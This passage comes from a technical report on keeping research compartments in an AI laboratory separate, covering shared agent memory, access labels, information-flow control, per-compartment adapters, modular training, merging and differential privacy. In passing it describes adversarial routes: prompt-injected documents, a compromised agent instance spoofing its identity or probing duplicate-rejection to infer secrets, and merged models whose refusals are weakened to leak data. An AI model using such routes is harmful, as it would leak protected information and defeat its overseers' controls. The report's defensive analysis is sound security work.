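Separate stores block more than labels do, but they offer no protection once someone combines material from two compartments, which is the situation labels are designed for.

### Telling agents what not to use

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a memory that lets agents working for different people learn from one another. For comparison, the researchers tested a version in which agents could read other users' preferences. The software labeled each preference with its owner, named the agent's own user and told the agent not to apply anyone else's preferences. Among the failed tasks, the researchers still found cases where agents had applied another person's preferences.

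Those agents had nothing to gain from the mistake, but an instance in A that finds B's data mixture could use it to improve its work. Gupta and colleagues found that agents are worst at withholding this kind of fact. An instruction also doesn't stop the stronger adversary, who reads the instance's whole context.

### Filtering what a search returns

A filter removes forbidden entries before the model sees them, so it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. It has to run before the software picks the best matches. Suppose the software takes the five closest notes and then deletes those from B. If three came from B, the instance in A gets only two notes, misses useful ones from A that ranked sixth or seventh, and can tell that another compartment has written about the subject. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, part of the database company's documentation, warns developers that filtering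 a limited page of results like this does not create an access-control boundary, and that storing a user's name with an entry doesn't mean every read will check it.

MemClaw, the commercial memory service measured in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had this second problem. The study's rule for a sound filter is

w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s)

where *r* is what the store returns to agent *a*, *w* is any entry in it, and auth(a, s) means that *a* may see entries with *w*'s scope *s*. The rule has to hold for every way of reading the store. MemClaw's searches often broke it, and agents could also fetch an entry directly by its identifier. The service sorts a customer's agents into fleets, and an agent with trust level 1 should not be able to read another fleet's entries. But when an agent fetched an entry by identifier, the software checked only that the agent and the entry belonged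 to the same customer. The operator fixed this the day after the measurements. Agents at level 1 then failed in all 36 attempts to read another fleet's entries, while agents at level 2, which have permission, succeeded in all 36.

In a separate test of the same service, agents from the wrong fleet made 80 searches and found nothing they weren't allowed to see. A laboratory that ran only that test would have concluded that the filter worked.

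A filter also has to identify the requester. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, put the filter in the software that runs all the agents, so that no agent can leave it out. An agent may read only entries that it wrote or that are labeled "shared", and the software treats a missing or garbled label as private. When every entry was set to private, none of 450 trials exposed one to the wrong agent. But this protection depends on identifying users correctly. For example, when several trials ran at once, using the requesting agent's identifier instead of the user's mixed up different users' information.

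An adversary who controls an instance in A could claim that the instance belongs to B. MemClaw guards against this by taking an agent's identity from its credential and ignoring any identity the agent supplies. In a laboratory, the trusted coordinator could issue these credentials when it starts each instance.

Even a store that never returns B's notes can reveal something about them. Many memory systems reject a new entry if it nearly duplicates an existing one, and MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 entries this way in one test. If a store compared new entries with the entries in every compartment, an adversary in A could submit guesses about B's data mixture and learn from the rejections which guesses were close.

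### When a model assigns the labels

AIM, a memory system from Microsoft, avoids this leak by comparing a user's private entries only with that user's other private entries. It also filters entries before ranking them, so one user's private entries are never candidates in another user's search. However, a language model decides which entries are private.

Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, tested those decisions on 672 simulated interactions with 93 users. Averaged across four subject areas, the best of five models chose the right label 96.0% of the time and the worst 89.5%. On coding, the area closest to AI research, accuracy ranged from 87.6% to 93.7%. The filter strictly enforces a label even when it is wrong.

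Suppose B saves each of its 100 settings in a separate note. At 96% accuracy, the model would mislabel about four notes. If all four became public, they would reveal about 80 of B's 2,000 bits. At 89.5% accuracy, the figure would be about 210 bits. The real figure could be higher, because the model's instructions class health, finances and personal preferences as private, and team deadlines and shared resources as public. B's data mixture looks more like a shared resource, so the model may label it public.

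AIM also has only two labels, "private" for one user and "public" for everyone. Instances in B therefore couldn't share notes among themselves without also sharing them with A, unless the laboratory registered all of B as a single user. For research secrets, it would be safer for the software to label every note by the instance's compartment than to have a model choose the label. The software already has a record of which compartment each instance belongs to.

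### What separate stores cost

With separate stores, a search from A can't return B's notes because they aren't in the database it searches. This is simpler to check than a filter, and in the AppWorld tests it was the only arrangement that stopped the search from returning other users' logins. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent systems usually share either all memory or none.

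*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) shows that separate stores can still leak through the tools an agent calls. The laboratory can also undo the separation, for example by running one dreaming process over all the stores.

ShareMem's results give an idea of how much separating users' memories would reduce agents' performance. Hu and colleagues compared agents without long-term memory, agents that remembered only their own user's sessions, and agents that could also read lessons from other users' sessions. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the same four models.

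| Task | No memory | Own memory | Own memory and shared lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating websites | 36.0 | 43.3 | 46.5 |
| Ordering and booking for a user | 7.1 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| Coding to a user's requirements | 1.9 | 67.3 | 68.6 |

Separating memories would preserve most of their benefit. On the website task, an agent's own memory provided about 70% of the total gain, even though, by design, it contained nothing about the website being tested. On the other two tasks, the agent mainly needed to remember what its own user wanted.

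Sharing helped most when an agent lacked relevant experience. In the website experiment, shared lessons added 4.1 points when agents had no experience of the site, 1.3 points when they had about half the relevant experience themselves, and nothing when they had nearly all of it. Instances in A mostly do A's kind of work and can all use A's store, so they would often have nearly all the relevant experience already. Instances would lose more from separate stores on problems that span compartments, such as the instability in C's training runs that came from B's data. The benchmarks provide little evidence about that loss, because they test agents on tasks much like those that others have already done.

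The gain also depended on good source material. The website lessons came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with records of agents' own attempts, the score fell by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 points without it, a difference large enough to cancel the advantage of sharing. A laboratory would use its agents' own records, though more capable agents should leave better ones.

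Sharing memory can save a lot of repeated work even when it barely improves the results. In *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), five users asked questions about news articles through six specialised agents. When half the questions overlapped, a shared memory reduced lookups by up to 61% compared with separate memories, at similar accuracy. The saving would matter more in a laboratory, where the repeated work might be a failed training run. However, three compartments with different jobs would probably have fewer questions in common.

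ShareMem also suggests a compromise. Its shared lessons describe how to do a task and which preferences to look up, and the agent gets the actual preferences from its own user's memory. Similarly, B could share the advice to decide the proportion of program code before choosing a vocabulary, without giving the proportion. This might protect a secret that consists of numbers, but not a new technique, because the procedure is then the secret. Even the protection for numbers depends on removing the specific values from the lessons, and ShareMem relies on a model to do that.

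### Labels that follow derived information

Suppose an instance with permission for both compartments, A and B, writes a summary comparing A's vocabulary with B's data mixture. Under Denning's rules, only someone cleared for both A and B may read the summary, so it can't safely be kept in either compartment's store.

Rezazadeh and colleagues' system, Collaborative Memory, has a rule of this kind. Each entry carries a permanent record of the agents that contributed to it and the resources they used, such as databases and tools. An agent working for a user may read the entry only if

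- the user may call every agent that contributed to it, and
- the reading agent may open every resource used to create it.

The summary's record would list both compartments' repositories. An instance in A can open only one of them, so the software withholds the summary. The software checks current permissions at every read, so a researcher who leaves B also loses access to old summaries that drew on B's work.

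An entry can be traced to its origin only if the record is complete. In MemClaw, researchers created 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before, and later traced every chain back to its origin with the correct authors. But their test program had recorded each link itself. An instance in A that had read B's note and then recommended a larger vocabulary might not list the note as a source. The software that runs the agent therefore has to record everything the instance reads, whether or not the instance considers it relevant.

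*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Its confidentiality labels list who may read each piece of data. When data is combined, FIDES automatically limits the result to people who may read every source. If Ana, Dev and Mei may read A's results, and Bo, Dev and Mei may read B's, then only Dev and Mei may read a summary of both.

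An agent in FIDES works as follows.

1. A tool returns data with a label.
2. If the label is stricter than that of the agent's context, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading what is in it.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can put a question to a second model that has no tools. The software can force the answer into a narrow format, such as yes or no.
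5. Before each tool call, the software compares the data's label with the list of people who can read the destination. It blocks the call if anyone on that list lacks permission.

The last step is ordinary program code, so neither an agent nor an attacker who has hidden instructions in a document can bypass it by persuasion. In tests, the checks blocked every such attack that would have broken the rules. The table shows how many ordinary tasks agents running GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

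| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where the rules rarely interfered and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's score on travel from 41% to 68%, and today's models would probably do better. In these tests, the software hid data because it was untrustworthy, not because it was secret, so separating research compartments could affect performance differently.

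FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It controls where data goes, but an adversary who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something from the agent's decisions, just as a reader in A could learn from a missing warning in the shared store. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read a secret could use hardly any tools with effects visible to others.

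Labels also have to be correct when they are first assigned. For example, FIDES can infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, even if someone has since forwarded it. Costa and colleagues warn that using a model's decisions to set labels could weaken the guarantee.

Despite these gaps, *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) recommends this approach to developers who can adopt only one advanced privacy measure. Of the mechanisms the paper surveys, only this one addresses both secrets assembled from harmless-looking pieces and secrets inferred across sessions.

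### Label creep

Labels accumulate as agents combine information, which security researchers call label creep. Suppose the laboratory runs 100 instances in each compartment and six more with permission for everything. Then 106 instances can read a note based only on work from compartment A, but only the six with full permission can read a summary that draws on both A and B.

Sharing was supposed to provide summaries of patterns across compartments, but almost no instance may read them. The same restriction applies to everything written by a dreaming process that reads all three stores. If the process discovers that a certain file type crashes the data loader, its warning gets the label "A, B and C", although it contains nothing secret.

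The laboratory can limit this by running a separate dreaming process for each compartment, or by hiding restricted data in variables until an agent needs it. Costa and colleagues also describe a method from earlier research that finds which parts of the context influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those parts alone. If A's notes alone produce much the same warning about the data loader, the warning needs only A's label. The method won't help with a finding that depends on two compartments.

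### Releasing a sanitised version

*Declassification* means deliberately giving information a less restrictive label. For example, a reviewer might remove the secrets from a summary that draws on A and B, then release the rest to everyone. The approved summaries Dr. Chen received were declassified this way.

Under the definition of noninterference, a lesson leaks B's secret if the lesson would be different had the secret been different. Searching the lesson for B's exact settings is a weaker test because it would miss "slightly more than a quarter", which reveals nearly as much as "27.5%".

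| Proposed lesson | Would it change with B's data mixture? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Jobs fail when the file server is over 90% full." | No | Release |
| "Use a larger vocabulary than usual." | Yes, if the reason is B's share of program code | Withhold |
| "Try several learning rates before a long run." | No, and outsiders know it already | Release |

The laboratory could partly automate this test by changing the settings in a copy of B's notes, having the model write the lesson again and comparing the lessons over many runs. But this would show only whether the lesson depends on the settings that someone thought to change. A lesson could also describe a new technique without mentioning any setting, so the reviewer has to know which techniques outsiders already know.

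The reviewer must also decide whether a lesson is worth sharing. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates choosing which memories should become common knowledge from controlling who may read them. In a secret project, the two decisions often conflict, because a finding that would help every compartment is likely to be part of the recipe.

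A model can do this job, but it will make mistakes. Rezazadeh and colleagues use one to redact or paraphrase entries before saving them, but they acknowledge that it may sometimes break the policy. The cleaning model in Yang and colleagues' tests often missed details in code. People may judge better, but they are slow. If agents propose 1,000 lessons a day and each takes two minutes to check, the laboratory needs about 33 hours of review every day.

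The laboratory can also restrict releases to a fixed format, as FIDES does with yes-or-no answers. A form with five yes-or-no questions and one choice from eight options carries at most 8 bits, whatever the agent enters. The laboratory can then keep a running total of bits for each compartment. At 8 bits per form, B would have to send at least 250 forms to reveal its whole fragment. Without a limit on the total, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the share of program code among 1,000 possible values. However, a form can carry only answers to questions that someone thought of in advance, so an unexpected finding still needs free text and a reviewer.

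Anyone who reviews lessons from B must know B's fragment to recognise it, so a reviewer for all three compartments must know the entire recipe. The laboratory can reduce this risk by having each compartment review its own releases. For a summary that draws on A and B, a reviewer from each would check for their own compartment's secrets. Neither may read the full summary, so someone with permission for both must divide it first.

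## Giving each compartment its own weights

Labels can keep B's notes out of A's context, but they can't separate the compartments again once a laboratory has trained one set of weights on records from all of them. A laboratory can avoid this by freezing a shared base model and storing what each compartment learns in a separate adapter. The software then loads A's adapter only for instances in A.

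### One adapter per compartment

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W + BA

B and A are the usual names for the two thin matrices and don't refer to compartments. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many as W, but their product is the same size as W, so the software can add it to W. Training changes only B and A.

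Let Δ stand for all the corrections in compartment A's adapter. An instance in A then produces

y = f(W + Δ, m, x)

where m is its saved notes and x is everything else it reads. If m and x contain nothing from compartment B, B's data can't affect the output as long as

- the laboratory trained the base W without B's data,
- it trained A's adapter without B's data, and
- the rule that chooses the adapter does not depend on B's data.

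This is full noninterference, even if B's adapter has memorised all of B's fragment. But if an instance in A found B's note in a shared store, training A's adapter on that session would break the second condition.

Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues built a system of this kind at MIT, described in *SecureLLM* (2024). They trained a separate adapter on each of three invented databases, and the software attached to the model only the adapters that matched a user's permissions. Each user therefore interacted only with weights trained on data that the user was allowed to see.

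Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, measured how much worse a model predicts text without the right adapter. They trained a separate adapter on each of 21 websites, gave the model the first half of a page and tested how well it predicted the second half. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For a Mistral model with 7 billion weights, perplexity was 1.9 when the software could choose from all the adapters and 28.2 when the one for that site was unavailable.

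However, AdapterSwap doesn't fully meet the condition on choosing adapters. It ranks them for each query with a statistical model fitted to sample pages from every site. The software then skips any adapter the user isn't allowed to use, but the ranking of the others still depends partly on the forbidden data. This probably reveals very little, but the guarantee is no longer exact. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a small neural network trained to recognise a user's access key and pick the matching adapter. A laboratory needs neither method if its coordinator already has a record of each instance's compartment, because a lookup table can choose the adapter.

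### Access to several compartments

Some people and instances have permission to access two or more compartments. For them, *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines access control as correct when the model answers each user using only general weights and weights trained on data that user may see.

They compared three ways of serving a user who has permission for two subject areas. To check that the adapters differed, they measured how much accuracy on a subject's questions fell when the software loaded adapters for other subjects. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

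| What the software loads | Drop in accuracy with the wrong adapters |
|---|---|
| Both adapters, averaging their effects | 20 points |
| One adapter made by merging the two | 18 points |
| One adapter trained on both subjects' data | 59 points |

The drops in the first two rows are small because the combined adapters were worse at their own subjects, not because knowledge had leaked to the wrong adapters. Adapters trained separately interfere with each other, and averaging more than two made performance collapse. Training a new adapter for each combination works best, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from seven for three compartments to 1,023 for ten. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer.

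They also tested whether an auditor could tell from the model's predictions which subject's training data the loaded adapter had learned from. The auditor nearly always could, which they took as evidence that the separation worked. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) used the same measure in *PermDoRA* and drew almost the opposite conclusion. Their adapters scored about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they took a score above chance to mean that their design offered no strong privacy guarantee.

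Both reflect the fact that an adapter carries recognisable traces of its own training data. For compartments, the important question is whether A's adapter carries traces of B's data. If one of B's notes had ended up in A's training data, the auditor's score would hardly change. Planting random strings in B's records and testing A's adapter for them would be a more direct check.

A laboratory also has to decide which groups should have a model. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose letting someone use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data. Microsoft, where they work, applies this rule in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own documents. Under the rule, a company that wants everyone to be able to use a model can train it only on documents that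 everyone may read. If the company trains the model on all its documents, the model may have almost no permitted users.

The method looks for a set of users and documents with as many permitted user–document pairs as possible. Suppose the laboratory with 100 instances in each compartment and six more with full permission also has 1,000 documents in each compartment and another 200 open to all.

| Who may use the model | Documents it may learn from | User–document pairs |
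|---|---|---|
| All 306 instances | 200 | 61,200 |
| The 106 with permission for A | 1,200 | 127,200 |
| The six with full permission | 3,200 | 19,200 |

By this measure, a model for each compartment is better than either extreme.

### FlexOlmo: modules trained apart

An adapter may be too small for a compartment that produces a lot of data. FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, uses much larger modules. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed it for organisations that want to build a model together but can't share their data.

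Each organisation freezes a copy of the same public model and trains a module alongside it. The module is a copy of part of each layer. Because every module is trained with the same frozen model, modules that have never trained together can still work together. A router scores the modules for each token and uses the highest-scoring ones. Each module comes with its own row of numbers for the router, based on its owner's documents, so the organisations don't have to pool their data to build the router either.

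The researchers combined a public model of 7 billion weights with seven modules, trained on datasets such as news, code and mathematics that stood in for private data. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined model. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

Removing a module can leave no trace of its data, because the other modules never learned from that data. An optional last step weakens this guarantee by training the whole router on public documents chosen to resemble each owner's private data. The choice of documents depends on the private data, so every module's row in the router then depends on that data too. The step raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4, and a laboratory that wants an exact guarantee could leave it out.

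Separation doesn't protect a module's data from someone who is allowed to run the module. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and had them continue each excerpt ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation nearly matched the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the documents, 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data alone, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module.

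In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computing power, and 51.5 with the same amount of data and about twice the computing power. Training separately was therefore an efficient use of computing power, but it produced a lower score from the same amount of data. FlexOlmo's score also comes from using all the modules together, which only someone with full permission could do. An instance in A would have only the public model and A's module.

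### GRAM: one training run with removable parts

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio developed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) so that a developer could remove dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from some copies of a model and leave it in others. It builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), a technique for controlling which weights each training example may change. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each restricted category to every layer of the model. Part of each layer then computes

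output = m₁E₁(input) + m₂E₂(input) + …

where E₁ is the large shared core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

When the training text belongs to a restricted category, the core and that category's module both process it, and the module always learns from it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as temporarily frozen at this point. But in Roland and colleagues' main experiment on realistic data, the core also learned from restricted text half the time.

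They varied this proportion in tests on children's stories, with four story topics as the restricted categories. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.7 means it does as well as the ordinary model did after 70% of its training.

| How often the core learns from restricted text | General stories | Restricted topics, module on | Restricted topics, module removed | Module removed, then retrained by an attacker |
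|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the core learn from restricted text improves the whole model, but more of the restricted knowledge stays in the core when someone removes the module. Not all of the score that remains after removal is leakage, since models that had never seen the restricted topics still scored 0.78 on them because children's stories have a lot in common.

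The guarantee wouldn't be exact even in the first row. GRAM also switches on a random module during some of the training on general text, so that the core learns to work with modules. The core then adjusts to module output that depends on restricted text. In a separate test without this step, the core scored 0.98 on general stories with every module removed but 0.87 with one switched on. With the step, both scores were about 0.93. A laboratory could shut off both routes into the core, but the model would probably perform worse when it used a module.

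In the realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on its category, even after an attacker retrained the model on 512 passages of restricted text. GRAM used the computing power of one training run, compared with five for separate models trained on filtered data. Results were similar for models of up to 5 billion weights.

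But separate adapters on a base that had never seen the restricted text did about as well as GRAM, so in this test the exact guarantee came with almost no loss of performance. Roland and colleagues note that the small amount of restricted data favoured adapters, which might do worse with more data.

GRAM's modules still worked well when several were on at once, whereas adding adapters together usually made them worse. GRAM also coped better when half of the training data had no category label, scoring 0.60 on restricted text after removal, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested a related method, also found that very little leaked from unlabelled restricted text into the rest of the model.

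These results are less reassuring for a short secret than for a whole subject, because the scores are averages over large amounts of text. Each category in the realistic test had about 40 million tokens of training data, and 2,000 bits spread over that many tokens is 0.00005 bits per token, so the core could contain all of B's fragment without any visible change in its score.

GRAM would also be hard to use for nightly updates, because it needs all the data during one long training run. It would suit a new release better. Anthropic has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

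### What a thief would get

These designs separate compartments in different ways, so they differ in what stolen weights reveal. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues keep all the knowledge in one model. Their software adds a subtle signal to each query to indicate the user's permissions, and they train the model to give sensitive information only when the signal allows it. Anyone who steals the weights therefore has all the knowledge, and can extract the sensitive parts by imitating the signal or training the model to ignore it.

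| Design | What keeps B's knowledge from A | What A's servers hold | What the laboratory's complete set of weights holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per compartment | A's weights never depended on B's data | The base and A's adapter | Every compartment's knowledge |
| FlexOlmo, without the optional router training | A's weights never depended on B's data | The public model and A's module | Every compartment's knowledge |
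| GRAM | Training directs most of B's knowledge into B's module | A's module, and a core that may have learned from B and C | Every compartment's knowledge |
| sudoLLM | The model's trained behaviour | Every compartment's knowledge | Every compartment's knowledge |

The third column assumes that the laboratory deletes other compartments' modules from A's servers instead of just switching them off. Roland and colleagues found that raising a GRAM module's contribution from zero back to one fully restored performance in its category, and a thief could easily do the same. The last column is the same for all four designs because separate weights protect compartments from one another, not from someone who steals the whole collection. The laboratory therefore has to encrypt each compartment's adapter with that compartment's own key.

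### How merging restores the leak

A laboratory with three good adapters will be tempted to combine them into one better model for everybody. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) gives the usual formula for merging models that started from the same base:

merged weights = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each τ is the change that one round of fine-tuning made to the base, and each λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that change to include. If the sum includes B's change, the merged model depends on B's data, and the guarantee no longer holds for an instance in A that runs it.

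Anyone with the base, A's adapter and the merged weights may be able to recover B's adapter. Suppose one weight in the base is 0.500, A's adapter adds 0.004 to it and B's subtracts 0.006. Merging half of each change gives 0.500 + 0.002 − 0.003 = 0.499. Subtracting the base and half of A's change leaves −0.003, and doubling that gives B's −0.006. If the laboratory merged all three adapters, the same subtraction would leave a mixture of B's and C's changes. Recovery would be only approximate if the merging method compressed the result, as some do.

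An adversary who can only ask a merged model questions might still extract information from it. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a model to answer requests for personal information, then contributes it to a merger. Other contributors have trained their models to refuse such requests, but the attacker's model weakens the refusals in the merged model, which then reveals personal details from another contributor's training data. An adversary who could influence the training of A's adapter might use the same method to extract B's fragment.

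Distilling the three adapters into a single model has the same effect as merging them, because it trains the new model to reproduce what each adapter learned. Under Denning's rules, either model needs the label "A, B and C".

A less obvious way for the laboratory to lose the separation is by updating the base model. Ramp Labs, a research group at the financial technology company Ramp, points out that a fine-tune works with only one base model and that developers must redo it for each new one. The laboratory must therefore retrain all its adapters whenever it changes the base. If it took the simpler route of training the new base on every compartment's records, the base would leak B's knowledge as version 2 did, however separate the adapters were.

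To keep the guarantee, the laboratory has to train the new base without any compartment's records and then retrain each adapter on its own compartment's data. Even this may not be enough if the laboratory uses its secret recipe to train the base, because the new weights would depend on B's data mixture even though no training text mentioned it. An adversary would probably struggle to recover the exact settings from the model's behaviour, but noninterference would no longer rule it out.

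### What separate weights cost

Small adapters take little storage and load quickly, so one group of servers can keep a single copy of the base and apply a different adapter to each request. But the servers are then a shared service. Loading the wrong adapter once would expose another compartment's knowledge, and one compartment's workload could affect another's response times, as in Lampson's examples. RAND's level 4 calls for few or no shared services. A laboratory following it would need a copy of the base for each of the three compartments, or 6 terabytes in total for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights. Each copy would be idle whenever its compartment had little work.

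Larger modules take more computing power to run. FlexOlmo's seven modules and public model have 37 billion weights altogether, compared with 7 billion in the public model alone. In one test, a version that used three modules per token needed 2.5 times as much computing power as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights.

The laboratory also loses whatever the compartments would have learned from one another. As a rough indication of how much this can matter, GRAM's score on restricted topics with the module on rose from 0.88 to 1.04 when the core could learn from all the restricted text. The loss was smaller in FlexOlmo's comparison with pooled data.

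But pooling the data doesn't guarantee that a model will combine it well. Alabdulkareem and colleagues also trained one adapter on all three of their databases. It correctly answered at least 98% of questions about a single database, but at most 1.7% of questions that required two or three. Combining the three separately trained adapters produced database queries that were, on average, slightly closer to the correct ones than the single adapter's. Only an adapter trained on questions spanning several databases answered nearly all such questions correctly.

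A laboratory might therefore lose little by separating routine work, but much more by having no records of work that spans compartments. It would need such records to train a model to recognise that B's data mixture was causing the instability in C's training runs. Only the few instances with permission for both compartments could produce those records or use the adapter trained on them.

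## Limiting or removing what the weights have learned

Separate weights keep B's knowledge out of A, but the laboratory then has no single model that learns from everyone. If it wants one, it can limit how much each record changes the weights, or try to remove B's knowledge afterwards. It can also test an update before releasing it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record. Let D be the training data, D′ the same data with one record missing, and M the training process, which is partly random. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

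Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for every record that might be missing and every set of outcomes O, and if the same holds with D and D′ swapped. One outcome might be that the finished model recommends 27.5% program code. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including the record makes this at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A small δ, such as one in 100,000, allows for rare exceptions. If both numbers are 0, the record doesn't change the probability of anything, which is noninterference.

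The limit holds whatever an adversary does with the finished weights. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) assumes an adversary who can inspect the weights and ask the model unlimited questions, and who already knows every other record.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. For each batch, the software

1. picks trajectories at random,
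2. calculates each one's gradient and shortens any that is longer than a limit C (clipping),
3. adds up the gradients, then adds random noise in proportion to C to every number in the total, and
4. updates the weights with the noisy total.

For example, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5. If C is 1, clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1. Removing that trajectory then changes the total by at most 1, and noise of about the same size makes the change hard to detect. Without clipping, one unusual trajectory could change the total by far more than the noise could hide. Every batch reveals a little more, so the software has to calculate ε for the whole training run.

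### A finding in 50 trajectories

Suppose DP-SGD guarantees ε = 1 for each trajectory, but B's best share of program code appears in 50 of them. Removing one trajectory leaves 49 copies of the figure. To compare the model with one trained without the figure, we have to remove all 50, and each removal can change a probability by up to a factor of e. The guarantee for the figure is therefore the much weaker ε = 50.

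The table shows what this means for an adversary who would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing 27.5%, taking δ as 0.

| Trajectories that contain the figure | Largest possible increase | Highest possible chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 times | 2% |
| 5 | 148 times | 15% |
| 7 | 1,097 times | No useful limit |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | No useful limit |

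Longer secrets are harder to guess, so a weak guarantee can still protect them. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculate that with δ at 0 and an ε of 50, a secret needs about 72 bits, plus another 7 to keep the adversary's chance of recovering it below 1%. B's whole fragment has 2,000 bits, so the adversary couldn't recover all of it. But three of its settings, which could be the most valuable ones, have only 60 bits between them, and the guarantee wouldn't protect those three at all.

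In practice δ isn't 0, and it grows even faster than ε. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, give the general rule for a fact that affects *k* records, which replaces δ with

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

If δ starts at one in 100,000 and ε is 1, this passes 1 when the finding appears in 13 trajectories. Since no probability exceeds 1, the guarantee then rules out nothing, even for the complete fragment. A calculation for the particular training method may give a better result, but the laboratory would still need to know how many trajectories contain the finding, including those where it is paraphrased.

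### Protecting a whole compartment

The laboratory could avoid having to count copies by treating everything from B as one record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes privacy units ranging from a single example to all the data of an organisation's users, and warns that very large units make differential privacy much harder to achieve.

When the privacy unit is all of B's trajectories, the software adds up their gradients and then clips the total to a length of at most C, whether the finding appears once or 5,000 times. At an ε of 1, the adversary's chance of guessing the figure 27.5% stays below 0.3%.

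But the laboratory's own agents can't learn the figure from the model either. When δ is 0 and ε is 1, all of B's records together can add at most about 1.4 bits of information to the weights, while a two-digit figure in an approved summary can carry 6.6 bits.

The main problem is that there are too few compartments. If 10,000 trajectories each contribute a gradient of length C, and all the gradients point the same way, their sum has length 10,000C, and noise of about C hardly matters. Three compartments can produce a sum of length 3C at most, and the same noise, added separately to each of millions of weights, would obscure most of it.

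A model would have trouble learning even a harmless lesson that all three compartments have learned. Suppose each has found that jobs fail when the file server is over 90% full. Removing the three compartments' records from training, one compartment at a time, changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e³, or about 20. If a model trained on none of their records would give this warning 1% of the time, a model trained on all three could give it at most about 20% of the time.

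The model could learn such lessons properly if they came from many more sources. If 500 teams across the company each counted as one record, a lesson they all shared could have up to 500 times the influence of one team. This would work for lessons such as how to restart a crashed job, use an internal tool, recognise a harmless error message or run a short test before a long experiment. It wouldn't work for B's data mixture, or for a pattern that only B's and C's records reveal together.

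The laboratory might therefore do better to leave the three compartments' records out of the shared training. The strict guarantee would have let the model learn very little from them anyway, and leaving them out would make the isolation exact.

### What privately trained models learn

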